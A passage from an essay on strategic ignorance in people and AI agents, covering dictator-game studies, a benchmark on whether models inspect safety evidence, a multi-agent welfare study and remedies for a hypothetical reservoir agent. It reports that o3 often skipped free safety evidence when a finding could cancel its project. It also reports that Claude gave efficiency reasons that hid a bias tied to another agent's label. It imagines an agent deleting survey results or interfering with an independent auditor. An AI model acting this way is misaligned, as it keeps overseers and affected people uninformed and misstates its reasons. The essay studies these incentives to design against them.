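Exley and Kessler also ran a control in which dictators were unlikely to be seeking an excuse for selfishness, because their payment went to a third person and they were dividing money between two strangers. Across their studies, which had 4,626 participants, 62 to 72 percent avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 41 to 55 percent avoided it when they had nothing to gain. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference to concern about one's image, which would explain 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance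 in the original game. The usual method, which compares the rate of avoidance with the rate of open selfishness, would have attributed more than half of the avoidance to image concerns in the three studies where they could apply it.

Further variations tested what explained the remaining avoidance. In one, both options paid the first person the same amount, so no conflict could arise and looking could only help the second. More than 40 percent still didn't look. Indifference doesn't explain this, because when people had the same information from the start, 92 percent chose the option that paid the second person more. Making people say whether they wanted to look before they could choose an option reduced avoidance the most, from 47 to 25 percent when one of the payments was their own and from 45 to 20 percent when neither was.

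tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, followed the same people through several kinds of decision over ten days. They criticise the inference from selfish choices to selfish motives. Anyone who hasn't looked, for whatever reason, knows only that A pays more, so A is the obvious choice. Their 878 participants divided money between themselves and a charity, or between two charities.

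| Decision | Participants who stayed ignorant | Change in choices when ignorance was possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own money against a charity's | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| One charity's money against another's | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Two charities, no conflict between them | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

The chance to stay ignorant changed people's decisions between two charities about as much as it changed decisions involving their own money. Of the people who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, 41 percent did so only in that kind of decision. About half of those were generous when they had the information but selfish when they could avoid it, so the behaviour of about 21 percent of the full group fits excuse-seeking. Another third of the full group stayed ignorant in every kind of decision, which looks like inattention, and 19 percent did so whenever looking might reveal a hard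 trade-off.

These categories are approximate because tho Pesch and colleagues inferred motives from patterns of behaviour. People who dropped out tended to be less generous, and those who stayed looked more often as the study went on. But two different methods suggest that excuse-seeking accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of avoidance in this game. In their 2025 review *Reluctant altruism*, Vu and Catherine Molho also list inattention as a cause of avoidance, alongside guilt and shame.

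Why the dictator didn't look matters a lot for predicting how an artificial agent will behave, though it makes no difference to the person who gets $1. An inattentive person will look if the screen makes the question prominent enough, but an end-read agent that has worked out that a survey will lower its score will refuse it however clearly someone asks.

A few people also avoid information in order to be kind. Grossman and Hua describe experiments in which the hidden payment was the dictator's own, and some dictators left it hidden to avoid temptation. This behavior disappears with small changes to the design.

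### AI models that can inspect or skip

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) adapts the idea to AI models in a benchmark called SAFE. Each scenario gives a model a professional role, such as the clinical director in charge of launching a system that prioritises emergency patients. The model can inspect evidence about the system's safety or skip it and launch. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns 0. If the model inspects the evidence, the inspection reveals a problem, and the model then chooses whether to halt, proceed or partly fix the problem.

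The 900 scenarios combine five fields with different values of four other factors: the chance that inspection will find a problem (10, 40 or 70 percent), how serious problems of that kind have been, the cost of inspecting, and whether the evidence is a named report or something the model has to search for. Tafveez ran each scenario five times on four models. The table gives inspection rates when a named report was directly available.

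| Model | Overall | Negligible problem → serious problem | 10% chance of a problem → 70% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% → nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% → 98% | 60% → 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% → nearly 100% | 60% → 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% → 89% | 40% → 53% |

The models responded strongly to how serious a problem might be, though the most serious kind also differed from the others by involving bias against a protected group and legal exposure. They responded much less to how probable a problem was. If every undiscovered problem made the launch fail, inspecting would be worth 150 points multiplied by the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at 10 percent, 60 at 40 percent and 105 at 70 percent. A model that maximised points would then give up 30 points to inspect in the last two cases but not in the first. This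 is only a rough standard, because the scenarios don't specify how often a missed problem causes a failure, but it suggests that probability should have mattered more than it did.

Skipping evidence that takes money, time or effort to get is not by itself a sign of strategic ignorance. Good's theorem covers only free information, and an agent with no wish to remain ignorant will still decline information that is not worth what it takes to get.

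### Whether a duty to act makes models look away

Tafveez ran a follow-up with 50 scenarios to separate the cost of inspecting from the consequences of knowing. Inspection was either free or cost 60 points. In some versions, a model that found a problem had to fix it before launch, and in some of these it was also told that this might delay or cancel the project.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
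| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, with a duty that might cancel the project | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Costs 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

Cost had by far the largest effect. When inspection was free, attaching a duty to it didn't deter GPT-5.5 or Opus at all. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the warning about cancellation, inspection recovered to 86 percent for o3 and 96 percent for Sonnet, so the threat to the project accounted for most of the deterrent effect. When inspection cost 60 points, adding a duty made two of the models inspect more often. With the warning included, GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 33 to 55 percent and Opus's from 72 to 96 percent. Tafveez suggests that mentioning obligations may make inspection seem like normal procedure.

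The main benchmark also suggests that models don't avoid information because of what it would oblige them to do. In one condition, asking for the evidence triggered a mandatory review that might cancel the project, which should have deterred models with that motive. GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet still inspected almost every time, and o3 inspected more than it did at ordinary high costs.

The models' explanations contain no sign of strategic ignorance either. Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, labelled between 99 and 100 percent of the reasons they gave for skipping as weighing costs against benefits, and none as strategic ignorance. Two people checked a sample of the labels for this first decision and agreed with them more than 90 percent of the time. However, a reason counted as strategic ignorance only if the model presented not knowing as an advantage in itself, and a model with that motive might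 not write it down.

Tafveez's other tests give a reason not to rely on these explanations. Changing vague background records into a named report, without adding any information about the risk, reversed 48 to 80 percent of a selected set of decisions to skip. Yet the models mentioned this change in only 20 to 68 percent of their new explanations. In contrast, Sonnet mentioned an increase in probability more than 90 percent of the time but changed its decision in only 30 percent of cases.

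So the behaviour is better evidence than the labels, and it weakens the strategic-ignorance reading for three of the four models. The evidence on o3 is less clear. Tafveez attributes its fall from 100 to 40 percent mainly to the threat to its payoff rather than to a wish to avoid the duty. But if strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn something because of what knowing it would require, refusing free evidence because a discovery could cancel the project seems to qualify. The end-read reservoir agent also refuses its survey only because of the effect on its score. In a further test on cases where o3 had skipped inspection, removing the duty made it inspect 64 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for Sonnet and none of GPT-5.5's 23 cases.

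Tafveez chose some of the follow-up's 50 scenarios for their low inspection rates, so the percentages don't estimate how often models look in general. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable, since each uses the same scenarios. All the decisions were also single exchanges in which the prompt pointed out that evidence was available. An agent at work would often have to notice for itself that something was missing. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

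The models mostly acted well on what they found. When a problem called for halting the launch, o3 halted 88 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 94 percent and both Claude models every time. But o3 skipped the evidence in about half of the scenarios, so a test that told it about the problem would have made it look much safer than it was.

### How models treat agents they already know about

An agent could look for everyone its actions affect and still care more about some of them for poor reasons. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, November 2026) examines how AI models treat other AI models. It defines *welfare regard* as a tendency to take others' good into account because it matters to them, not because they are useful to somebody else. Whether AI models have welfare is disputed, and the study measures only behaviour that looks like regard for it.

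Researchers tested five models in seven settings. In one, a model could give up its place in a queue for computing time so that another agent could finish its work. In another, it managed an agent that was receiving hostile comments, and could comfort it or complain on its behalf. Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard 38 percent of the time on average, and the other four did so 27 to 32 percent of the time. Taken together, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted an agent they managed in 43 percent of cases, but supported a struggling peer in only 14 percent.

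In a closer study of Claude Opus 4.8, Cassel and colleagues had it review a conversation in which one agent was abusing another, and told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened. Claude always intervened when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. These results come from the three of six conversations in which that number made any difference. The choice resembles the one between identified and statistical lives, because the abused agent is in the conversation under review, while any victims in the other conversations are only possible. Claude gave those possible victims some weight, which a known-only objective would not.

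The recipient's label had a large effect on whether Claude shared resources with another agent. The researchers varied the agent's real identity and its displayed name separately. Claude shared with GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8 in 51 percent of cases, but with Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5 in only 15 percent. The agent's real identity made no significant difference. Claude usually explained its generosity as efficiency and its refusals as a need to focus on its own task, without mentioning the label. It rated the two models' abilities about equally, so a difference in expected competence doesn't explain the result.

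Mahtani's hospital patients have different prospects depending on whether the doctor identifies them by name or by bed. Claude's recipients did better or worse depending on a name that anyone could have changed. An agent like this might treat somebody badly even after finding them and adding them to the list of individuals it counts.

Other influences were easier to defend. When Claude designed experiments on other models, it voiced more concern for larger ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between size and concern across 66 models. In one case, Claude reasoned that a small model was unlikely to be capable of suffering that matters morally, but that it should still think honestly about the risk. This is closer to weighting individuals by probability than to dropping everyone below a threshold. Claude also helped a distressed peer far more often as the distress increased.

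Cassel and colleagues can't say whether concern for welfare caused any of this. A model might instead be following human manners or avoiding anything that resembles harm. The model already knew about every recipient in these settings, so the study doesn't measure whether a model would look for others.

A known-only agent may also leave out people it has found if it doubts that they exist. Suppose the reservoir agent receives the letter from downstream but suspects that its designers made it up as a test, so it gives the settlement only a 0.8 chance of existing. With a threshold of 0.9, a known-only agent would still leave the writers out and divert the water. An all-affected agent would share the water, because sharing scores 600 and diverting scores −200.

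### What a direct test would require

None of these studies gave a person or a model an objective that counts only known individuals. The dictators chose whether to learn about an effect on a partner they already knew existed. In SAFE, a discovery changed what a model should do but not whose welfare its score counted. Cassel and colleagues studied how models treated other models they had already encountered.

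The reservoir example could be a direct test. Researchers could tell a model that its score is the total welfare of everyone in its register at the end of the episode, and then offer it the free survey. Some models would skip the survey through inattention, as people do in the hidden-information game. A better version would run the survey automatically and let the model give up units to stop it. An inattentive model would give up nothing, while a model maximising its score at the end of the episode would give up as many as 200 units when the settlement had a probability of 1/2. With a threshold of 0.9, the maximising model would also stop the survey at a probability of 0.89 but welcome it at 0.91, and neither laziness nor a general dislike of bad news would explain that reversal. Models with a fixed list or an all-affected objective would serve as controls.

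Putting the objective in a prompt would test whether a model can work out the incentive and is willing to act on it. A model might survey the valley anyway, because its training gave it other reasons to care about whoever lives there. To find out whether the incentive can shape behaviour without anyone explaining it, researchers would have to train models on the score over many episodes in which finding people sometimes lowers it.

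## Ways to remove the incentive, and what each costs

If training on such a score taught agents to avoid surveys, designers would have to change the objective or the rules around it. The table compares six ways to do this when the settlement has a probability of 1/2 and the survey is free and complete. The figures for the reservoir are the author's own.

| Remedy | Best score without the survey | Expected score with it | Value of the survey |
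| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (end-read objective) | 1,000 | 800 | −200 |
| Weight everyone by the probability that they exist | 600 | 800 | +200 |
| Fix the list at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Count whoever a complete survey would find, whether or not anyone makes it | 600 | 800 | +200 |
| Subtract 300 for not looking | 700 | 800 | +100 |
| Treat an agent that doesn't look as knowing about the settlement | 600 | 800 | +200 |
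| Have an independent body search for people and keep the list | 600 | 800 | +200 |

Four of the remedies give the same +200, but they come apart once the probabilities or the quality of the search change.

### Changing whom the objective counts

Weighting people by the probability that they exist makes the objective equivalent to the all-affected one, so Good's theorem applies to every free survey, not only this one. But this disadvantages the people the agent already knows. If no survey is available, the agent shares, and half the time the town gives up 400 units for a settlement that doesn't exist.

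With a fixed list, the agent diverts the river regardless, which is worth 250 to everyone affected, compared with 800 for an informed agent that counts them all. This may be acceptable if someone else protects those left off the list, such as a regulator that sets a minimum flow.

The counterfactual method can be applied to the list by counting everyone a specified inquiry would reveal. The agent then can't keep people off the list by not inquiring. But the method protects people only if the inquiry would find them. Suppose the inquiry has a 0.5 chance of finding the settlement if it exists. The 50 people then have a 1/4 chance of counting, so diverting without a survey is worth 1,000 − 1,500 × 1/4 = 625, and the agent diverts. It does so whenever the inquiry's chance of finding the settlement, if it exists, is below about 0.53.

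This remedy still does better than a legal duty to search. Under that duty, an end-read agent whose approved search had found nobody would resist a further survey. With this remedy, a further survey is worth exactly 0 to the agent if the specified inquiry has found nobody, because the survey can't change what the inquiry found.

The designers must decide in advance what the inquiry consists of, when it would take place and what counts as finding someone. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise might be "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify while the agent is running. A register that people can correct would need a similar compromise.

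### Changing the consequences of not looking

In the reservoir example, a penalty for not looking must exceed 200, but this threshold depends on the stakes. It is 40 when the settlement has a probability of 0.1, and 356 at 0.89. If diverting gave each townsperson +20 instead of +10, the penalty at a probability of 1/2 would have to exceed 700. If the people downstream were at −30 whatever the agent did, a survey couldn't help anybody, but the penalty would have to exceed 750 to force one.

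An excessive penalty is wasteful. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent would sacrifice up to 800 units of the town's welfare for a survey, while an all-affected agent would sacrifice only 200. At a probability of 1/2, a penalty of exactly 400 makes the two agents agree, because ignorance inflates the end-read score by that amount. Diverting without a survey scores 1,000, but the best uninformed act is worth only 600. Designers would have to calculate the all-affected values to set the right penalty for every decision, and they could then use those values as the objective instead.

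Imputing knowledge to the agent avoids having to choose a number. If the agent declines the survey, the scorer counts the people downstream as if the agent had known about them. Diverting is then not worth the risk, and the agent's best option is to survey. But this works only if the rule applies at a probability of 1/2, and legal tests that require a "high probability" probably don't. Under such a test, the survey would again be worth −200.

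The rule also needs someone to find out later whether the settlement exists. If nobody does, the scorer has to presume that the settlement exists, even when this is very unlikely. At a probability of 0.01, the agent would give up as much as 396 units for a survey worth 11 to an all-affected agent. Setting a minimum probability would limit this waste but bring back the incentive just below the minimum. With a minimum of 0.3, the survey would be worth −116 at a probability of 0.29.

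An independent body could search the valley by the end of the year and list everyone it found. The agent would then want its own survey before setting the gates, because the 50 people will count whether or not it looks. But it would also have a reason to interfere with the body. It would sacrifice up to 200 units to stop the search, or up to 400 to keep those people off the list if it already knew that the settlement existed. It would gain another 400 by getting the body to register 50 contented strangers, each at +8, whom the agent can't affect. So the agent shouldn't control the body's money or its sources of information.

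### Effects on creating, removing and forgetting people

The next table assumes that each objective adds up welfare, and that the specified inquiry covers people alive at the start.

| Remedy | Reason to create people? | Reason to remove people? | Reason to forget people? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability weights | Yes, if their lives would be good | Yes, if the rest of their lives would be bad | No |
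| Fixed list | Not for their own sake | Yes, if they are listed and the rest of their lives would be bad | No |
| Specified inquiry | Not for their own sake | Yes, if it would find them and the rest of their lives would be bad | No |
| Penalty for not looking | Yes, if they would raise the score | Yes, if they lower the score and the dead leave the list | Yes, if they lower the score |
| Imputed knowledge | Yes, if they would raise the score | Yes, if they lower the score and the dead leave the list | Only if the rule doesn't cover forgotten facts |
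| Independent body | Yes, if the body would list them | Yes, if they lower the score and the body strikes off the dead | No, but it may try to get entries deleted |

The penalty is the least effective option here because it keeps the end-read objective and corrects only one of its faults. An agent that surveys the valley, deletes the result and then diverts incurs no penalty and still scores 1,000.

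Counting everyone by probability removes every reason to stay ignorant, but it keeps the total view's reason to create happy people. Suppose the agent shares the water, so the town's 100 people have +6 each. If it instead founded a second town of 200 people at +6, everyone in the first town would fall to −5. The total would rise from 600 to 700, so the agent would do it. More information would not change its choice.

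Designers can treat this separately by counting only people who will exist whatever the agent does, and weighting each of them by probability. The survey would still be worth +200, since the agent's choice doesn't determine whether the settlement exists. The second town would count for nothing. This approach shares a drawback with necessitarianism, because the agent would be indifferent between a future with miserable people and one with different, happy people.

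### Whether an agent ought to find out before it acts

Penalties and imputed knowledge treat failing to look as a fault, so their defenders need to explain why an agent ought to look. The usual explanation is that the duty to look derives from other duties. In *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, Pongiglione (2021) gives the example of a driver who should check behind the car before backing up to park, because drivers have a duty not to harm people.

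The explanation works well if the duty not to harm people applies whether or not the agent knows about them. But some philosophers prefer *subjective* theories, which tell people to do what they believe will keep a promise or avoid a harm. These theories are easier to follow, because people can usually tell what they believe. Smith (2014) raised a problem for these theories in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, and Swenson (2016) sets it out in detail in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*.

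Claire, a manager, has to lay off one employee. The most just choice is to lay off whoever she believes is least productive. If she doesn't know who that is, the second-best choice is to lay off the most recent recruit, Max. She could find out, and it seems clear that she should. But on a subjective theory, Claire will do her duty either way, because she will fulfil whichever duty she acquires, which is to lay off the least productive person if she finds out who that is and to lay off Max if she doesn't.

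The duty Claire would acquire by looking is weightier, meaning that violating it would be worse, but Smith argues that this is no reason to acquire it. Suppose Devon can promise to feed either Kate's cat or Fred's goldfish next week, and both friends could easily find someone else. Breaking the promise about the cat would be worse, but Devon has no reason to prefer making that promise. Smith concludes that breaking a promise has negative value, while keeping one has no positive value of its own. If duties that come from new information work the same way, Claire scores zero whether she looks or not, and the theory can't require her to look.

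The reservoir agent is in a similar position if it has duties only to people it knows about. If it surveys and finds the settlement, it acquires a duty to share and fulfils it. If it doesn't survey, it fulfils its duty to the town. On Smith's accounting, it leaves no duty unfulfilled either way.

Swenson replies that Claire's second-best solution is regrettable in a way that feeding the goldfish isn't. An employer who can't afford a living wage, and pays as close to one as possible, does nothing wrong but falls short of an ideal that other employers meet. Claire likewise meets the ideal of justice in layoffs only if she looks, whereas Devon can keep all his promises with either pet. Swenson proposes that acts are worth more the closer they come to such an ideal, and that when ideals conflict, the more important one takes priority. So Daisy, whose daughter is seriously ill, should research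 the best clinic even if she will then have to travel there and break a promise to give a lecture.

This is a plausible account of Claire, but Swenson partly works out what an ideal contains from the judgment that the agent ought to look, so the account doesn't fully explain that duty. It also protects the people downstream only if the ideal already includes them. An ignorant agent falls short if the ideal is to do what the agent believes is best for everyone affected, but meets it perfectly without a survey if the ideal covers only the people the agent knows about. In *The Problem of Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach (2020) argues that duty-based theories can instead value information as decision theory does. For the reservoir, that would give the same +200, again provided that the duty to the people downstream exists before the agent finds them.

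### Avoiding knowledge that would change what one does

Licon (2025), in *You Oughta Know*, starts from people's motives instead. Winston likes meat but suspects that eating it is wrong. He avoids discussing it with vegetarians and throws away their leaflets, because he expects their arguments to persuade him and make him stop. Licon argues as follows:

1. Some people choose to remain ignorant of something that would be enough to make them act as morality requires.
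2. Choosing this kind of ignorance is wrong, barring exceptional cases.
3. So these people act wrongly, and have a duty to acquire the knowledge.

The duty applies only to people who can acquire the knowledge and are aware that it would motivate them. Winston's evasions show that he meets both conditions, since he couldn't avoid the arguments on purpose if he had no access to them or no idea how they might affect him. The exceptions are cases where a weightier duty favours ignorance, for example because acting on the knowledge would cause more suffering than it prevented.

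Licon distinguishes this from ordinary culpable ignorance. A surgeon who knowingly lets her training lapse is culpable because her ignorance endangers patients, whereas Winston needs the knowledge because it would get him to act.

One objection is that people who know enough to avoid information know too much to plead ignorance. Licon answers that a vague suspicion can be enough to guide someone away from information without making them culpable. Self-deception can also weaken the effect of strong evidence, as when Erica reads a credible pamphlet about sweatshops and decides that her favourite shoe company must be an exception. These replies show that strategic ignorance is possible, but they are in tension with Licon's further claim that it reveals a person's blameworthiness. If Erica's suspicion is too weak to make her culpable for buying the shoes, something else about it would have to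 make her culpable for not investigating.

The end-read agent fits Licon's conditions well, because the survey is free and the agent knows that finding the settlement would lead it to share. A fixed-list agent would divert the water no matter what it found, so on Licon's argument it has no duty to look. This is a limitation of the argument, because the people downstream need protection from both agents. Licon also assumes that the avoided knowledge would reveal a real wrong, but in the reservoir case there is only an even chance that anyone lives downstream.

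*Must We Worry About Epistemic Shirkers?* (Bruno 2024) deals better with uncertainty. In its example, Terry unsubscribes from his favourite singer's channels because she has started posting about ethics and he would rather not learn which of his habits are wrong. The next day she reveals that a company uses child labour to make its trainers. A week later, after the company has purged the information from the internet, Terry buys a pair. If people are blameworthy only for breaching duties they were in a position to know about, Terry seems to escape blame.

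One remedy is to add a duty not to make one's duties unknowable. But people could avoid learning of that duty too, for instance by staying away from moral philosophy, and a further duty against doing that would have the same weakness. Jan Willem Wieland tried to stop this regress with a duty that also forbids people to make that duty itself unknowable. Bruno objects that most people have never heard of such a principle, so it can't count as knowable to everyone who needs it.

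Bruno's own solution needs no special principle. People who avoid information to escape an obligation must already suspect that they might have one, so they are to blame for recklessly going ahead anyway. This seems right, and it supports the legal recklessness standard on moral grounds, but it has the same gap, since it doesn't cover an agent that has never thought about people downstream.

### When a search can stop

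Any duty to look also needs a limit. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that a duty to question all one's beliefs seems like bad advice, while a duty to reflect a reasonable amount is too vague to help.

Hartford (2019), in *How Much Should a Person Know?*, doubts that anyone can draw the limit well. In one example, Samuel buys vegetables without realising that horribly exploited workers harvested them. If he could easily have found this out, it seems fair to blame him. But the internet has made so many such facts easy to find that trying to keep up with them all would take over a person's life. A duty strict enough to condemn Samuel would therefore demand too much when applied to all of them, and a more lenient duty would excuse him.

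Hartford thinks several limits fail. One is to require only knowledge of widely publicised facts, but people often focus on the wrong things. Another, which Alexander Guerrero and Gwen Bradford favour, is to match the effort to the moral stakes, but Samuel doesn't know the stakes until he has looked.

Hartford's dilemma is a good reason to let agents stop searching, but a weaker reason to let them ignore people they haven't found. An all-affected agent can compare the value of a survey with its cost. When the probability *p* of a settlement is low, a complete survey is worth 1,100*p*, so if it costs 20 units, the agent should survey a valley only where *p* is above about 1/55. It still counts the people who may live in the valleys it doesn't survey. A settlement with a probability of 0.01 reduces the value of diverting by 15 units. If the diversion would affect 30 such valleys, a known-only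 agent would ignore them all. For an all-affected agent, they would together reduce the value of diverting by 450 units, which is enough to make it share without surveying any of them.

This calculation needs at least a rough estimate of the probability and the harm, so it doesn't fully answer Hartford's point about people who are unaware of the stakes. An agent can partly address this by setting aside some of its effort for general searches, guided by how often earlier searches found people nobody had expected.

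### Tiny chances of vast populations

Weighting people by probability causes a different problem when there is no limit to how many people there might be. The reservoir agent shares whenever it expects more than about 13 people downstream, so someone who wanted it to share could describe larger and larger hidden populations until one outweighed the town.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) uses *fanaticism* for the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse, and likewise for good outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid something like this. Suppose you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more happy year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability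 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the odds. After 50,000 swaps, you have traded a certain year for a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Every theory must therefore accept one of three uncomfortable results:

- *Recklessness:* for any certain benefit, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some larger benefit with that probability is better.
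- *Timidity:* sometimes no increase in a benefit, however vast, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity:* A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

An objective that maximises expected value is reckless if the value it can assign has no upper limit. Total utilitarianism is reckless about creating good lives for this reason, and so is the all-affected objective if it counts the people an agent might create. The all-affected objective also treats harms this way, since a small enough chance of a large enough harm to the people downstream can outweigh any benefit to the town. Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite benefit above every finite benefit.

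One option is to limit total value, so that additional lives eventually add almost nothing. This wouldn't give the agent a new reason to avoid surveys, because the value of an act would still depend only on the state of the world. But the importance of helping people would depend on strangers far away. If distant galaxies already held enough happy people, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions in extreme poverty could have only trivial value. To stop vast hidden populations from dominating the reservoir decision, the limit would have to apply to harms. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on harms especially hard to believe, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

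Timidity also conflicts with some easy choices. Suppose a raffle gives a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000, except that in one percent of the winning cases it saves only 999. That is surely better. Each further improvement multiplies the main benefit by ten but saves one fewer person in that one percent of cases. After 1,000 steps, the raffle saves an astronomical number of people with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original raffle, although every step looked like a clear gain.

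Another option is to ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, a policy known as *Nicolausian discounting* after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. But an outcome can always be split into less probable ones by describing it in more detail. The reservoir agent might divide an even chance of a settlement among 1,000 possible sites, each with a probability of 1/2,000. If it ignored probabilities below 1/1,000, it would ignore the settlement altogether. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues more generally that some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, none of which an agent should ignore, so the policy needs a way to distinguish these lotteries from the cases it was designed for.

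Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, *tail discounting*, which uses the extreme ends of the range of possible results only to break ties. A result counts as extreme if the probability of doing at least that badly, or at least that well, is below some threshold. Splitting the settlement among 1,000 sites no longer matters, because they all lead to the same result of −500 and together have a probability of 1/2.

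But tail discounting can bring back the incentive to avoid information. Suppose the threshold is 1/1,000, and there is a 0.0009 chance that a hidden city of a million people lies downstream. The agent ignores this possibility, so it values diverting at 1,000. A free survey has a one-in-ten chance of raising an alarm, which would increase the city's probability to 0.009. Otherwise the survey rules the city out. After an alarm, the agent could no longer ignore the city and would share. It therefore expects 0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 960 from surveying, which is less than 1,000, so it refuses the survey. An all-affected agent would value the same survey at +360. The incentive is much narrower than under a threshold of 0.9 because it concerns only very improbable people, but the possible harm may be largest in those cases.

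For a reservoir, the agent may not need any such rule. If the land downstream could feed at most 100,000 people, a settlement with a probability below about 1 in 7,500 can't change the decision. More extreme claims also deserve lower probabilities, and a hidden population of trillions should have left traces that somebody would have noticed. But these facts are specific to valleys, and they don't guarantee that probabilities fall faster than populations grow in other cases. An agent whose choices could affect all future generations would have no comparable limit on the number of people at stake.
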